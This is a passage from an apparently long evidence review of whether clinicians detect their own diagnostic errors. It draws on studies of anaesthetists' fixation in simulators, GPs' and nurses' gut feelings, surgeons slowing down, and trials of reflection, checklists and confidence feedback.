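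Some details of the model do not fit the residents well. Its fixated doctor never leaves the first diagnosis, whereas the fixated residents considered 3.8 diagnoses on average and kept returning to a favourite. The model does not allow a doctor to return to a dropped diagnosis. Its rule that no evidence can lower belief at *e* = 1 follows from the choice of formula, and nobody has measured *e* in a real doctor. The family doctors in the staged experiments often changed their minds when the findings went against their diagnosis.

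The model is more useful for showing that doubt would help a doctor only if it were stronger when the diagnosis is wrong than when it is right. A doctor who became more doubtful of every diagnosis would move from the first column of the table towards the last, and would stop fixating on one diagnosis but start jumping from one to another. Early in a case, the doctor has almost no evidence on which to base the more selective kind of doubt.

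### Experienced anaesthetists

Rudolph's residents had not finished their training, so fully qualified anaesthetists might have done better. In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992), Howard Schwid and Daniel O'Donnell gave one set of simulated emergencies to ten residents, ten anaesthetists on a medical faculty and ten in private practice. A program on a personal computer displayed the patient's monitors and calculated the patient's response to each treatment.

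Of the 30 anaesthetists, 19 (63%) made fixation errors, which Schwid and O'Donnell defined as failing to revise a plan when the signs did not fit it. Even if all ten residents were among the 19, at least nine of the 20 experienced anaesthetists were too. In their summary, *APSF Sponsored Simulator Research Aims at Reducing Errors*, Schwid and O'Donnell report that the two experienced groups averaged about eight years of practice and that all 30 participants made at least one potentially dangerous error.

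One of the emergencies was anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that makes blood pressure collapse and the heart race. Only 40% of the anaesthetists diagnosed it. Many assumed the heart was racing because the patient was too lightly anaesthetised, and gave more anaesthetic without checking the blood pressure. Light anaesthesia can also cause a fast pulse, so only the low blood pressure would have given them a reason to doubt their explanation.

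Anaesthetists who gathered more information during the allergic reaction diagnosed it more often. Those who rechecked the blood pressure only every three minutes made more treatment errors than those who checked more often. An anaesthetist can check frequently by routine, without first feeling uneasy. However, the checking may not have caused the better results, because more capable anaesthetists may also check more often.

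Three in ten participants, including some experienced ones, undertreated very low blood pressure while they looked for its cause. Their uncertainty may have been justified, but the patient needed treatment whatever the diagnosis was.

Experience did help in one emergency, where the breathing tube had gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe, so the monitor showed no carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. All 20 experienced anaesthetists recognised this, but two residents did not. One thought the patient's airways had closed up, and the other decided that the monitor was broken. Like the family doctors who explained away signs of heart disease, the second resident saw the decisive finding but found a reason to ignore it. A tube in the gullet produces a clear sign and immediate effects, which makes it easier to learn from experience.

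DeAnda and Gaba (1991), in *Role of experience in the response to simulated critical incidents*, put eight experienced anaesthetists through emergencies that 19 trainees had already faced in a more realistic simulator. The experienced anaesthetists tended to react faster, but the difference between them and second-year residents could have been due to chance. The experienced anaesthetists also still made unplanned errors. The study could have missed a real advantage because the experienced group had only eight people and individuals differed widely. But it does not support the idea that an experienced anaesthetist reliably catches what a trainee misses.

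Fixation errors were common in the trainees' own sessions. In *Unplanned incidents during comprehensive anesthesia simulation*, DeAnda and Gaba reviewed recordings of 19 simulations with first- and second-year residents and counted 132 incidents that the researchers had not planned. They classed 20.5% of these (about 27) as fixation errors, more than one per session on average. Other human errors made up 65.9%.

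Even experienced people may not know where their knowledge has gaps. Cook and Woods suggest that professionals can get by for years on a few familiar methods, and so never run into the situations that would expose what they don't understand. They quote a pilot who discovered such a gap in a flight simulator: "I never knew that I did not know this." Before discovering a gap like this, a person has no reason to feel doubt.

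### Noticing trouble and finding its cause

When a patient deteriorates, a doctor may quickly see that something is wrong without suspecting their own diagnosis. In *The response of anesthesia trainees to simulated critical incidents*, Gaba and DeAnda (1989) recorded how long 19 trainees took to detect the problem in each of five emergencies and how long they took to begin correcting it.

The trainees noticed a disconnected breathing circuit in 21 seconds on average and quickly began to fix it. When a breathing tube had slipped too far in and supplied only one lung, they took 105 seconds to detect the problem but 555 seconds to correct it. An abnormal heart rhythm with low blood pressure took 111 seconds to detect and 365 to correct. The trainees took nearly four minutes to find a kinked drip line, but then fixed it quickly.

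A doctor who sees the kinked line also sees how to fix it. A misplaced tube produces signs that could have several causes, so a doctor who notices them still has to work out what is wrong. The second-year residents were better than the first-years at correcting problems overall, but the study found no clear effect of experience on detecting them.

These times therefore give only limited support to the claim about experts. The trainees noticed most of the emergencies within two minutes on average, which takes skill, but they were noticing a change in the patient rather than an error in their own reasoning. Rudolph's residents also had no trouble seeing that the oxygen was falling, yet 32 of them never solved the problem.

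### Who catches a wrong diagnosis

Some of the best-known observations about this come from nuclear power plants, where control-room crews diagnose faults from their instruments. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook cite 1987 work by David Woods and colleagues on successful and unsuccessful attempts to revise a wrong assessment. Individuals and teams fixated on a wrong explanation usually needed someone with a fresh point of view to break them out of it. The original crew had the same instruments and more time to study them, but a newcomer was more likely to see that the explanation did not fit.

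Woods and Cook give no counts for this finding, so we can't tell from it how often crews corrected themselves. They also say "usually", which allows for exceptions. Rudolph's adaptive residents dropped several wrong diagnoses without waiting for someone new to arrive. They did so after working through the treatments for a diagnosis and seeing them fail, which was hard evidence to reinterpret.

Newcomers have an advantage because they have not spent the last hour interpreting each finding in the light of one explanation. They presumably lose some of it if the first thing they hear is the crew's diagnosis. The advantage evidently doesn't last long, since Rudolph's residents were newcomers, called in to take over the anaesthetic, and 11 of them became fixated on a diagnosis of their own within 25 minutes. Second readers, whom some hospitals use to reduce diagnostic error, depend on the same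 advantage.

People are much better at catching their own slips. A slip is an action that differs from what the person meant to do, such as turning the wrong knob or misreading a dial. *Perspectives on Human Error* reports that pilots often noticed when they had misread an instrument or operated a control incorrectly. Someone who slips still has the correct intention in mind and can compare the result with it. A doctor who means to give one drug but picks up another can discover the slip by glancing at the label.

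When the assessment is wrong, comparing the action with the intention gives false reassurance. A doctor who wrongly diagnoses asthma and gives an asthma drug has done what they intended. Checking the label, dose and route won't reveal the mistake, which is in the intention. Only the patient's response can expose it, and the doctor has to interpret that too. So if most of the errors that experts catch are slips, catching many of them is weak evidence that they also catch wrong diagnoses.

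Cook and Woods describe a real operation in which the staff made the right checks and still missed the cause. A patient's blood pressure was too high at the start of heart surgery, so the anaesthetist switched on a device that fed a pressure-lowering drug through a tube. An alarm sounded because a valve further down the tube was closed. The anaesthetist opened the valve and restarted the device, but the staff had assembled it in a way that let the drug run freely once the valve was open. The device measured flow by counting drops. The drug was now pouring through too fast to form any, so the same alarm sounded, as if nothing were flowing.

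By then the patient's blood pressure was falling. The anaesthetist concluded that the patient no longer needed the drug and pressed "off". This cut the power to the device, but the drug kept flowing. When the team searched for the cause of the low pressure, they looked at the device, saw that it was off and ruled it out. A metal cover around the bag kept them from seeing that it was emptying.

The team noticed the emergency at once and treated it well. The drugs they chose to raise the patient's blood pressure were right for an overdose they did not know about, and the patient came to no harm. They discovered the overdose only when they were hanging a bag to start a continuous infusion of one of those drugs and saw the nearly empty bag on the same stand.

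## Studies of unease and slowing down in everyday practice

Some of the best evidence that experts notice when their reasoning is going wrong comes from doctors and nurses at work. General practitioners (GPs) often report that a patient worries them before they can explain why. In *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice*, Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues (2009) held group discussions with 28 Dutch GPs, who described two kinds of gut feeling. A sense of alarm is a feeling that something is wrong with the patient when the doctor has no objective grounds for it yet. A sense of reassurance is feeling sure how the patient will do and what to do next, even without a clear diagnosis. In *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice*, Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues (2009) reported that a panel of 27 current and former GPs later agreed on definitions of both.

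Some of the GPs described a sense of alarm that grew gradually during a consultation, as the claim predicts. At other times the alarm came suddenly and then faded. They felt it when something did not fit what they knew about the patient or the disease.

Doctors' memories are a poor guide to how accurate these feelings are, because someone who remembers the successes vividly and dismisses the false alarms will overrate the feeling. One GP in the discussions recalled a man with a tight chest but no clear signs of a heart attack. The GP distrusted the situation, and the man was in fact having a heart attack. The GP added that it would not matter if the next four patients referred had nothing wrong with them.

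### What alarm predicts in general practice

Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 Spanish GPs to record their gut feelings in a questionnaire after each consultation, before anyone knew the outcome. The patients were 1,487 adults with a new complaint. The GPs had a sense of alarm in 21.7% of consultations and a sense of reassurance in 75.3%. The researchers then searched the patients' records for new diagnoses of cancer or other serious disease.

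They could follow 1,385 patients, of whom 64 had a serious diagnosis within two months. The GPs had felt alarm about 59.3% of these patients (the sensitivity) and had not felt it about 79.4% of the others (the specificity). The likelihood ratio was 2.8, so alarm nearly tripled the odds of a serious diagnosis. In 1,000 patients, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Serious diagnosis within two months | No serious diagnosis | Total |
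|---|---|---|---|
| GP felt alarm | 27 | 197 | 224 |
| GP felt reassured | 19 | 757 | 776 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

About one in eight alarms was followed by a serious diagnosis, compared with one in 40 reassurances. The AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, here 0.69. That is slightly better than the 0.64 for faculty internists' doubts about their diagnoses of difficult written cases.

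The odds of a serious diagnosis were still about five times as high when the GP felt alarm, even after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age and sex, the type and length of the visit, and whether the patient had any of a list of symptoms linked to cancer. But the analysis reduced symptoms to a single yes-or-no entry, so some of the alarm may have come from ordinary clinical signs that the GP saw or heard but the analysis did not include.

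Asking about a feeling may also help produce it. The Spanish GPs reported one kind of gut feeling or the other in 97% of consultations, yet those in the Dutch discussions said they were mostly unaware of feeling reassured. Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues also counted an alarm when a GP answered that the question about gut feelings did not apply but agreed with any of four statements related to alarm. They suspect that taking part made the GPs more suspicious than usual. In an earlier Danish study that measured suspicion differently, GPs suspected serious disease in only 5.7% of consultations. Within two months, 9.8% of those suspicions proved right, which was no better than in Spain. The Spanish figures therefore show what GPs feel when they are asked about it on a form, and they may have these feelings less often when they are not asked.

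Alarm can also look more accurate than it is because it leads to tests. In the following six months, GPs made outpatient specialist referrals for 52% of the patients who had alarmed them and 32% of the others. Suppose 10 in every 100 patients in each group had a hidden disease that only a specialist would find. The specialists would find about five cases per 100 patients in the first group and three in the second, so alarm would seem to predict disease even though the disease was equally common in both groups.

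Extra tests and referrals probably do not explain the whole result. Patients who had alarmed their GP were about five times as likely to receive a serious diagnosis within two months, but only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as likely to have the various tests and referrals. The gap in diagnoses narrowed later. Among patients who had no serious diagnosis at two months, about 7% of the alarm group and 3% of the reassured group received one in the next four months. The gap could have narrowed because tests brought some diagnoses forward, or because GPs mainly sense illness that is already well under way.

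### Gut feelings about cancer

Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020) combined four studies in *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* and found that the odds of cancer were about four times as high when a GP had recorded a gut feeling (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 7.9). Results varied a good deal between the studies.

They also concluded that the feeling became more predictive as GPs gained experience and knew the patient better. In one study, when GPs with more than 15 years' experience referred patients on a gut feeling, 43% of those patients were diagnosed with cancer within three months, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs. This is some of the best evidence that experience makes a doctor's unease more predictive, but it isn't conclusive. Experienced GPs may have older patients, who are more likely to have cancer. Or they may report a gut feeling only in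 the more obvious cases, which would raise the share that prove right but leave more cancers unsuspected.

Yao, Kaneko and colleagues (2023), in *Gut feeling for the diagnosis of cancer in general practice*, estimated how well GPs' gut feelings detect cancer. Across the four studies with usable data, GPs had a gut feeling about 40% of the patients with cancer (the sensitivity) and no gut feeling about 85% of those without it (the specificity). None of the studies met all the reviewers' quality criteria. At these rates, if 1,000 patients with symptoms saw their GPs and 12 had cancer, the GPs would have a gut feeling about five of the 12 and 148 of the other 988.

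A feeling this inaccurate can still justify referring a patient. English guidelines recommend urgent investigation once the chance of cancer reaches 3%, which means accepting about 32 false alarms for each cancer found. Yao and colleagues calculate that a gut feeling meets this standard if more than 1.15% of the patients with symptoms have cancer. Denmark and the United Kingdom already accept a GP's gut feeling as a reason for referral to some cancer services. But by the same figures, GPs have no gut feeling about most of the cancers they see, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that a patient doesn't have cancer.

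GPs can also find it hard to act on a gut feeling. Smith and colleagues report that some specialists doubted the value of gut feelings, so some GPs ignored theirs, left them out of referral letters, or chose tests that did not need a specialist's approval.

### Unease that contradicts the doctor's own assessment

A sense of alarm is a judgment about the patient, not about the doctor's own reasoning. In the Spanish study, GPs judged correctly in the 27 cases per 1,000 where they felt alarm and the patient proved seriously ill. Their most dangerous mistakes would be among the 19 cases where the patient was seriously ill but the GP felt reassured, and so had no warning. Some of those 19 may not have been mistakes, because the illness may have started after the visit.

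One of the Spanish results hints at the other kind of doubt, about the doctor's own grasp of the case. GPs felt alarm in 30% of consultations held in a language other than their native one, compared with 20% of those in their native language. They may have sensed that they could have misunderstood the patient. The study does not report whether these extra alarms were right more often than the others.

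A better test would look at doctors who have reached a conclusion but feel that it is wrong. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) came closest to this. Doctors in Belgium saw 3,890 children with a recent illness. At the end of each visit, before any test results arrived, they answered two questions, and the answers could disagree. The first was whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness. The second was whether they had an intuitive feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why.

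The doctors judged that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill, but still had the feeling about 46 of them. Two of those 46 later went into hospital with a serious infection, compared with four of the other 3,323. The likelihood ratio was 25.5, far higher than in the studies of adults. If this figure is right, a doctor who feels uneasy despite a reassuring examination should take that feeling very seriously. Acting on it could have caught two of the six missed infections, but would also have raised 44 false alarms.

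But the result depends on two children. The confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 7.9 to 82, and the ratio would have been about 13 if the doctor had not had the feeling about one of them. The researchers also counted "unsure" answers as if the doctor had the feeling. In four of the six missed infections, the doctor had no feeling that the assessment was wrong.

Much of the unease seems to have started with the parents. The odds that a doctor had the feeling were about 36 times as high when parents were concerned that this illness differed from earlier ones. The researchers had told the doctors beforehand that the feeling might come from the parents' behaviour, which may have strengthened the link. Still, parents know how their child normally behaves and, unlike the doctor, have not just examined the child and concluded that the illness is mild. A doctor who becomes uneasy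 because a parent is worried has received a useful warning from someone else, much as the doctors in intensive care did when a colleague recorded a different diagnosis.

Of the 21 children in the whole study who had a serious infection, nine were not referred at the first visit, and the doctor had felt that something was wrong with four of those nine. One of the four was a three-year-old who was irritable and crying in an unusual way. The doctor thought the child had a virus, but it was pneumonia. The doctors may have taken other precautions, such as arranging to see the child again.

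More experienced doctors were less likely to have a feeling that contradicted their assessment, and when they did, it was about as accurate as their junior colleagues'. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn to include the cues behind such feelings in their ordinary assessment.

*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), a larger English study, did not find the same effect. It followed 8,377 children with a cough and a respiratory infection. For 20% of them, the GP or nurse practitioner had a gut feeling that something was wrong. Of these children, 1.8% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest. But after Turnbull and colleagues allowed for other predictors, including wheezing and the skin drawing in between or below the ribs, the feeling made almost no difference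 (adjusted odds ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89).

They also tried a narrower definition, closer to the Belgian one, which counted the feeling only when the clinician's impression was of a mild illness. With the feeling defined this way, the odds of admission were 1.26 times as high when it was present, with an interval from 0.38 to 4.13. The feeling could still be a useful warning sign, but not one as strong as the Belgian estimate. The two studies are not fully comparable, because the English one included only respiratory infections and counted admissions for croup and other illnesses that would not have met the Belgian definition of a serious infection.

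The English clinicians still acted on their gut feelings. They prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and 26% of the others, and the difference remained after Turnbull and colleagues adjusted for how ill the children seemed. If the antibiotics prevented some admissions, the feeling was more accurate than it appeared in the study. Turnbull and colleagues doubt this mattered much, because two other studies found that antibiotics did not reduce admissions for such infections.

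A feeling that doctors call intuitive often comes with signs they could name. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children at a hospital emergency department in Riga, of whom 46 had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with 23 of those 46, and in 21 of the 23 they had also noted at least one recognised danger sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing. Their sense of reassurance was more useful. They felt reassured about 46 of the 162 children, and only two of those had a serious infection. The doctors often reported neither feeling, so they may have kept reassurance for the clearest cases.

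### Nurses' worry

Hospital nurses spend more time with each patient than doctors do, and many hospitals treat a nurse's worry as enough reason to call for help. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that tools for spotting patients who are getting worse often include nurses' worry, though what counts as worry is not always clear.

In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four wards of an American hospital to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift, and again whenever their worry changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse believed the patient was already getting worse. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift).

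A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and a score of 4 had a ratio of 40.4. The AUROC was 0.92 or 0.96, depending on how the researchers grouped the scores. No other result on clinicians' unease is nearly as strong. However, transfers were so rare that even with a score of 4, the chance of one rose only from 0.15% to 5.8% a day.

Part of the accuracy may come from the nurses' own actions. Nurses who gave a score of 4 called a doctor or another senior clinician 98% of the time, and in 63% of cases someone called the hospital's emergency team within a day. A worried nurse can therefore start the process that ends in intensive care, although other staff still have to agree to the move. However, a worry that led to successful treatment on the ward counts as a false alarm, which makes the nurses look less accurate than they were.

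Reviewers who did not know the scores confirmed that the patient had been getting worse in 77% of the 492 events that nurses had flagged. But they reviewed only flagged events, so they could have missed patients who got worse without worrying anyone and recovered on the ward. High scores can also reflect worry with an obvious cause, such as a collapse in blood pressure, which a nurse can recognize without intuition.

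Nurses on a ward have good conditions for learning which worries to trust. They watch the same patient for hours and often find out within the shift whether a worry was justified, which is the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. Reviewers confirmed 79% of the events flagged by nurses with more than a year's experience and 68% of those flagged by newer nurses. In the simulation study, nurses with 12 years' experience were no more accurate than students, but they could not compare a patient's condition with how the patient had looked that morning.

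Earlier research had suggested that nurses worry before a change in a patient's pulse, blood pressure or breathing. The review *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* found that nurses often described this, but the evidence was retrospective, so hindsight may have made their worry seem clearer than it was at the time.

A nurse's worry can expose a doctor's mistake, for example when a patient gets worse on treatment for the wrong disease. In that case, the doctor did not notice the mistake alone and still has to respond to the nurse. Even after a worry score of 4, the clinician the nurse called came to the bedside only 43% of the time.

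### Surgeons who slow down

Surgeons do much of their work with little deliberate thought, so they have to recognise when to pay closer attention. For *'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010), Moulton, Regehr and colleagues interviewed 28 surgeons at four Canadian hospitals about these moments. The surgeons had planned some of them before the operation, because a step was always risky or a scan had shown something unusual. Others came in response to something unexpected, such as a tumour stuck to the tissue around it.

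The same team also watched five surgeons who operate on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, over 29 operations and 147 hours. *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010) describes responses ranging from stopping the operation altogether to "fine-tuning", in which surgeons kept operating while attending to a minor problem. Surgeons could also fail to slow down when they should have. The researchers call this "drifting", and it led to errors and near misses.

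These observations fit all three links of the claim better than most other evidence does. The surgeons slowed down without a researcher asking how confident they were, and the observers could see much of this directly, without relying on the surgeons' memories.

The studies don't report how often surgeons slowed down when nothing was wrong, or how often they failed to slow down when they should have. The surgeons also had unusually good reputations, which is why the researchers chose them, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. And planned slowing doesn't depend on doubt that arises during the operation, since a surgeon who always slows down before tying a particular blood vessel will do so even when everything feels fine.

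Experts don't agree closely on when to be concerned. Laurent St-Martin, a researcher in Moulton's group, asked ten surgeons who had each done more than 250 gallbladder removals to think aloud while watching videos of the operation. Some moments worried most of them, but overall they varied considerably in when they became concerned. According to a summary in the Medical Council of Canada's *Towards an Assessment Tool for Surgical Judgement*, the experts recognised the same cues but drew different conclusions about what they meant for the operation. Some of this variation may reflect different but equally safe ways of operating. Where it doesn't, some surgeons were worrying needlessly or others were missing a danger.

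Surgeons who fail to slow down may have noticed a problem and explained it away. In early interviews for Leung and Moulton's *Contextualizing the Use of Heuristics and Biases* (2010), surgeons blamed their failure to slow down on time pressure, distraction, fatigue, overconfidence and ego. Leung and Moulton suggest that overconfident surgeons may look for information that lets them dismiss a discrepancy. Hindsight may have affected the surgeons' answers.

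Surgeons removing a gallbladder can cause serious injury by mistaking one duct for another. They have to cut the small duct that connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and the typical error is to cut the main duct in the belief that it is the small one. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports that Way and colleagues analysed 252 bile duct injuries from keyhole operations and traced 97% mainly to a visual illusion. The surgeons were operating correctly on what they believed was the right duct. Only a small minority of the injuries came from a lack of technical skill alone.

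According to *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury*, surgeons in these cases did not question which duct they were looking at or correct the mistake, even when they noticed irregularities. But Way and colleagues studied only operations that ended in injury, so their analysis leaves out surgeons who caught the mistake in time.

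## Trials of ways to make doctors reconsider

Doctors may often fail to question a wrong diagnosis by themselves, so researchers have tried using prompts, procedures and colleagues to make them reconsider. The remedy researchers favour depends on why they think diagnoses go wrong.

One explanation for diagnostic errors is bias. Its best-known advocate, the emergency physician Pat Croskerry, starts from the idea that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic (System 1) and the other slow and deliberate (System 2). He argues that errors happen when fast thinking produces a wrong diagnosis and slow thinking fails to catch it, so doctors should learn the common biases, slow down and check their diagnoses.

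The rival explanation is that doctors make these errors because they lack knowledge. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues accept that there are two ways of thinking but argue that both depend on knowledge. The fast one draws on the doctor's experience and the slow one on formal learning. A doctor who never learned that pain in the right arm can come from the heart won't discover it by rereading the patient's notes.

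*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) defends the bias account against Norman but concedes that the steps of clinical reasoning "may not be apparent even in the mind of the clinician". If so, doctors will find it hard to inspect those steps. Most researchers now accept that bias and knowledge both matter, according to *Diagnosing virtual patients*. Even so, doctors who look again at the same facts should correct many of their errors if bias is the main problem, but few if the main problem is missing knowledge.

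### A second look

*Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of this with 47 residents. The residents first worked quickly through 16 written cases, giving one diagnosis for each. They then went through all 16 again and were told to reconsider every diagnosis carefully and either keep it or change it. Nobody told them how to reconsider or which diagnoses were wrong.

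They changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses (8%), and about four in ten residents changed none at all.

| | Right after second look | Wrong or partly right after second look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 306 | 3 | 309 |
| Wrong or partly right at first | 16 | 420 | 436 |

The net gain was 13 diagnoses, which raised accuracy from 41.5% to 43.2%.

About nine in ten of the diagnoses the residents changed had been wrong or incomplete. But they changed only about one in eight of their faulty diagnoses, compared with one in fifty of their right ones. If we treat the decision to revise as a warning signal, its AUROC is about 0.55.

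When the residents did change a faulty diagnosis, the new one was fully right less than a third of the time. This fits the knowledge account, since people who know an answer tend to give it straight away. Monteiro and colleagues favour that account, and compare the residents with psychology students, who got 66% of general-knowledge questions right when they answered at once and 4% right when they put a question off and came back to it.

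The bias account can also explain the result. The residents spent an average of 17 seconds on each case the second time, compared with 97 the first time, and they may have misread it the same way again, as the family doctors seem to have done with the man with chest pain. Residents who could reread the full case made more changes than those who saw only the main complaint and a photograph, but they were no more accurate.

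Third-year residents changed fewer of their diagnoses than first-years did (5% versus 10%), although the third-years' initial diagnoses were not clearly more accurate.

Telling doctors to be careful from the start has done no better. Monteiro and colleagues cite a series of experiments in which residents told to work slowly were no more accurate than residents told to work quickly. In another experiment, a warning that the cases were extremely difficult improved accuracy, but the researchers could not repeat the effect with new cases.

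### Reflection in set steps

A more demanding method is deliberate reflection, which Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and colleagues developed. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the steps. The doctor gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those one would expect but that are absent. The doctor then thinks of alternative diagnoses and does the same for each before making a final choice.

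Guided reflection has the best evidence of any remedy in this field. Prakash and two co-authors reviewed 44 studies of ways to improve diagnosis, with 4,380 participants, and estimated its effect size at 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by how much scores vary between people. At 0.38, the average doctor who reflected would outscore about 65% of the doctors who did not. The reviewers could not estimate the effect of any other method because of weaknesses in the other studies.

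Full reflection takes five to seven minutes a case, which its developers consider too long for everyday practice. Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, in *Think Twice* (2020), therefore tried shorter versions on 167 physicians who had just sat the Swiss internal medicine exam. Each physician diagnosed eight difficult cases, returning to each before starting the next. One group simply looked at the case again. The other groups wrote down findings that supported their diagnosis, findings against it, or both.

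The average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26, where 1 would mean every diagnosis was right. A second look took about 108 seconds, so the physicians spent roughly 45 minutes on second looks for each additional right diagnosis.

There was no clear difference between searching for contrary evidence and searching for supporting evidence. On the bias account, searching for contrary evidence should help most, because people neglect it. Scores rose by 0.04 in the group that searched for contrary evidence and by 0.07 in the group that searched for support, a difference that could be chance. Mamede and colleagues point out that they did not ask anyone to think of alternative diagnoses, which is part of the full method. That may be the important step, because the family doctors in the distortion experiments mainly underrated how well findings fitted the rival diagnosis.

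Naming alternative diagnoses did not help in an experiment with 186 medical students. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, asked one group for first impressions of four cases. Two other groups reflected in set steps and were asked to name either two alternatives or six, though those asked for six named only three on average. The reflecting groups' final diagnoses were right in 42% and 41% of cases, compared with 47% for the first-impression group. Reflection led students to correct 30 wrong diagnoses and abandon 40 right ones. These differences could be due to chance, but they show no sign of a benefit.

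The reflecting students listed the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases, but in nearly 30% of cases they listed it and then chose another. They seem to have lacked the knowledge to weigh it against the alternatives, much like the anaesthesia residents who jumped from one plausible diagnosis to the next. Mamede and colleagues likewise argue that reflection helps only people who know enough to recognise which findings matter.

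The trials therefore only partly support each account. When physicians reflect on a case, they correct some of their errors without new information, so they must already have had the knowledge they needed. But students gain little from the same exercise, and even physicians fail to correct most of their errors on hard cases.

### Checklists and training about bias

Shorter tools have smaller effects. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined experiments on checklists, reflection prompts and similar aids that doctors could use at work. Without three studies in which participants had trained with the tool first, the effect size was 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29). If accuracy varied between doctors as much as it did between Lambe's students, this would be a gain of about five percentage points, compared with nine or ten for guided reflection.

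A checklist may work mainly by prompting the doctor to re-examine the patient. In *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?* (Sibbald, de Bruin and Cavalcanti, 2013), residents examined a mannequin that simulates heart conditions and then received a checklist of the main parts of the examination. According to Mamede and colleagues, the checklist helped residents who could examine the mannequin again but not those who had to rely on what they had already found. A doctor can't recover a missed finding by thinking harder, because it isn't in memory.

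Teaching doctors about bias has had negative results, according to Monteiro and colleagues. One difficulty is that even physicians who review other people's cases at leisure can't agree on which biases are present.

A related method, cognitive forcing, gives doctors a routine that makes them stop and question themselves. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) reviewed studies of cognitive forcing and guided reflection and found that both consistently improved reasoning. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) later tested a tool called SLOW on medical professionals diagnosing cases designed to induce bias, but it made no difference to accuracy, according to *Diagnostic Reboot* (Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues, 2021).

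Walayat and colleagues developed a tool and tried it on a hospital ward. Senior residents were to use it whenever a patient's diagnosis was still uncertain 24 hours after admission. Only seven patients qualified while the tool was in use, too few to show whether it worked. The rule would also miss any patient whose team was confident in a wrong diagnosis, because it applies only when the team already has doubts.

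Teaching doctors about diseases seems more promising than teaching them about their own thinking. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* reports an experiment on the tendency to favour a diagnosis because a similar case comes easily to mind. The researchers had 91 Brazilian residents practise telling apart diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. A week later they primed the residents with one disease, then tested them on cases that resembled it but had other causes. The earlier practice improved accuracy on those misleading cases. If that finding holds up, the two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a bias can be real even if knowledge of the diseases is the best protection against it.

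### Feedback on confidence

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition suggest that prompt feedback on how each case turned out might also help doctors learn which of their diagnoses to distrust.

An experiment by Nederhand and colleagues seemed to support this. Medical experts and students who learned the right answers to three cases were better calibrated on the next three. But the cases were easy, and Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* that someone who keeps getting easy cases right can look well calibrated by reporting high confidence in every answer, without judging any particular case.

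Kuhn and colleagues repeated the test on harder cases. They gave 12 cases to 69 residents in general practice and showed half of the residents the correct diagnosis after each case. Both groups diagnosed about 42% of the cases correctly, and feedback did not clearly improve calibration.

| Average confidence (1 to 9) | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Diagnosis wrong | 5.3 | 5.1 |
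| Difference | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Feedback lowered the residents' confidence mostly in cases they had diagnosed correctly. If anything, their confidence became a worse guide to which diagnoses were wrong, although Kuhn and colleagues analyzed right and wrong answers separately only after seeing the main result. The residents had learned that they made many mistakes, but not how to identify them.

More detailed feedback might do better. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns’ confidence–accuracy calibration*, gave Dutch medical interns 20 chest X-rays to diagnose. One group received no feedback, another was told only whether each answer was right, and a third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays. The table gives results for the 116 interns who finished.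 *R*² runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely average confidence was related to average accuracy.

| | No feedback | Right or wrong | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Confidence | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| *R*², easy X-rays | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| *R*², difficult X-rays | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

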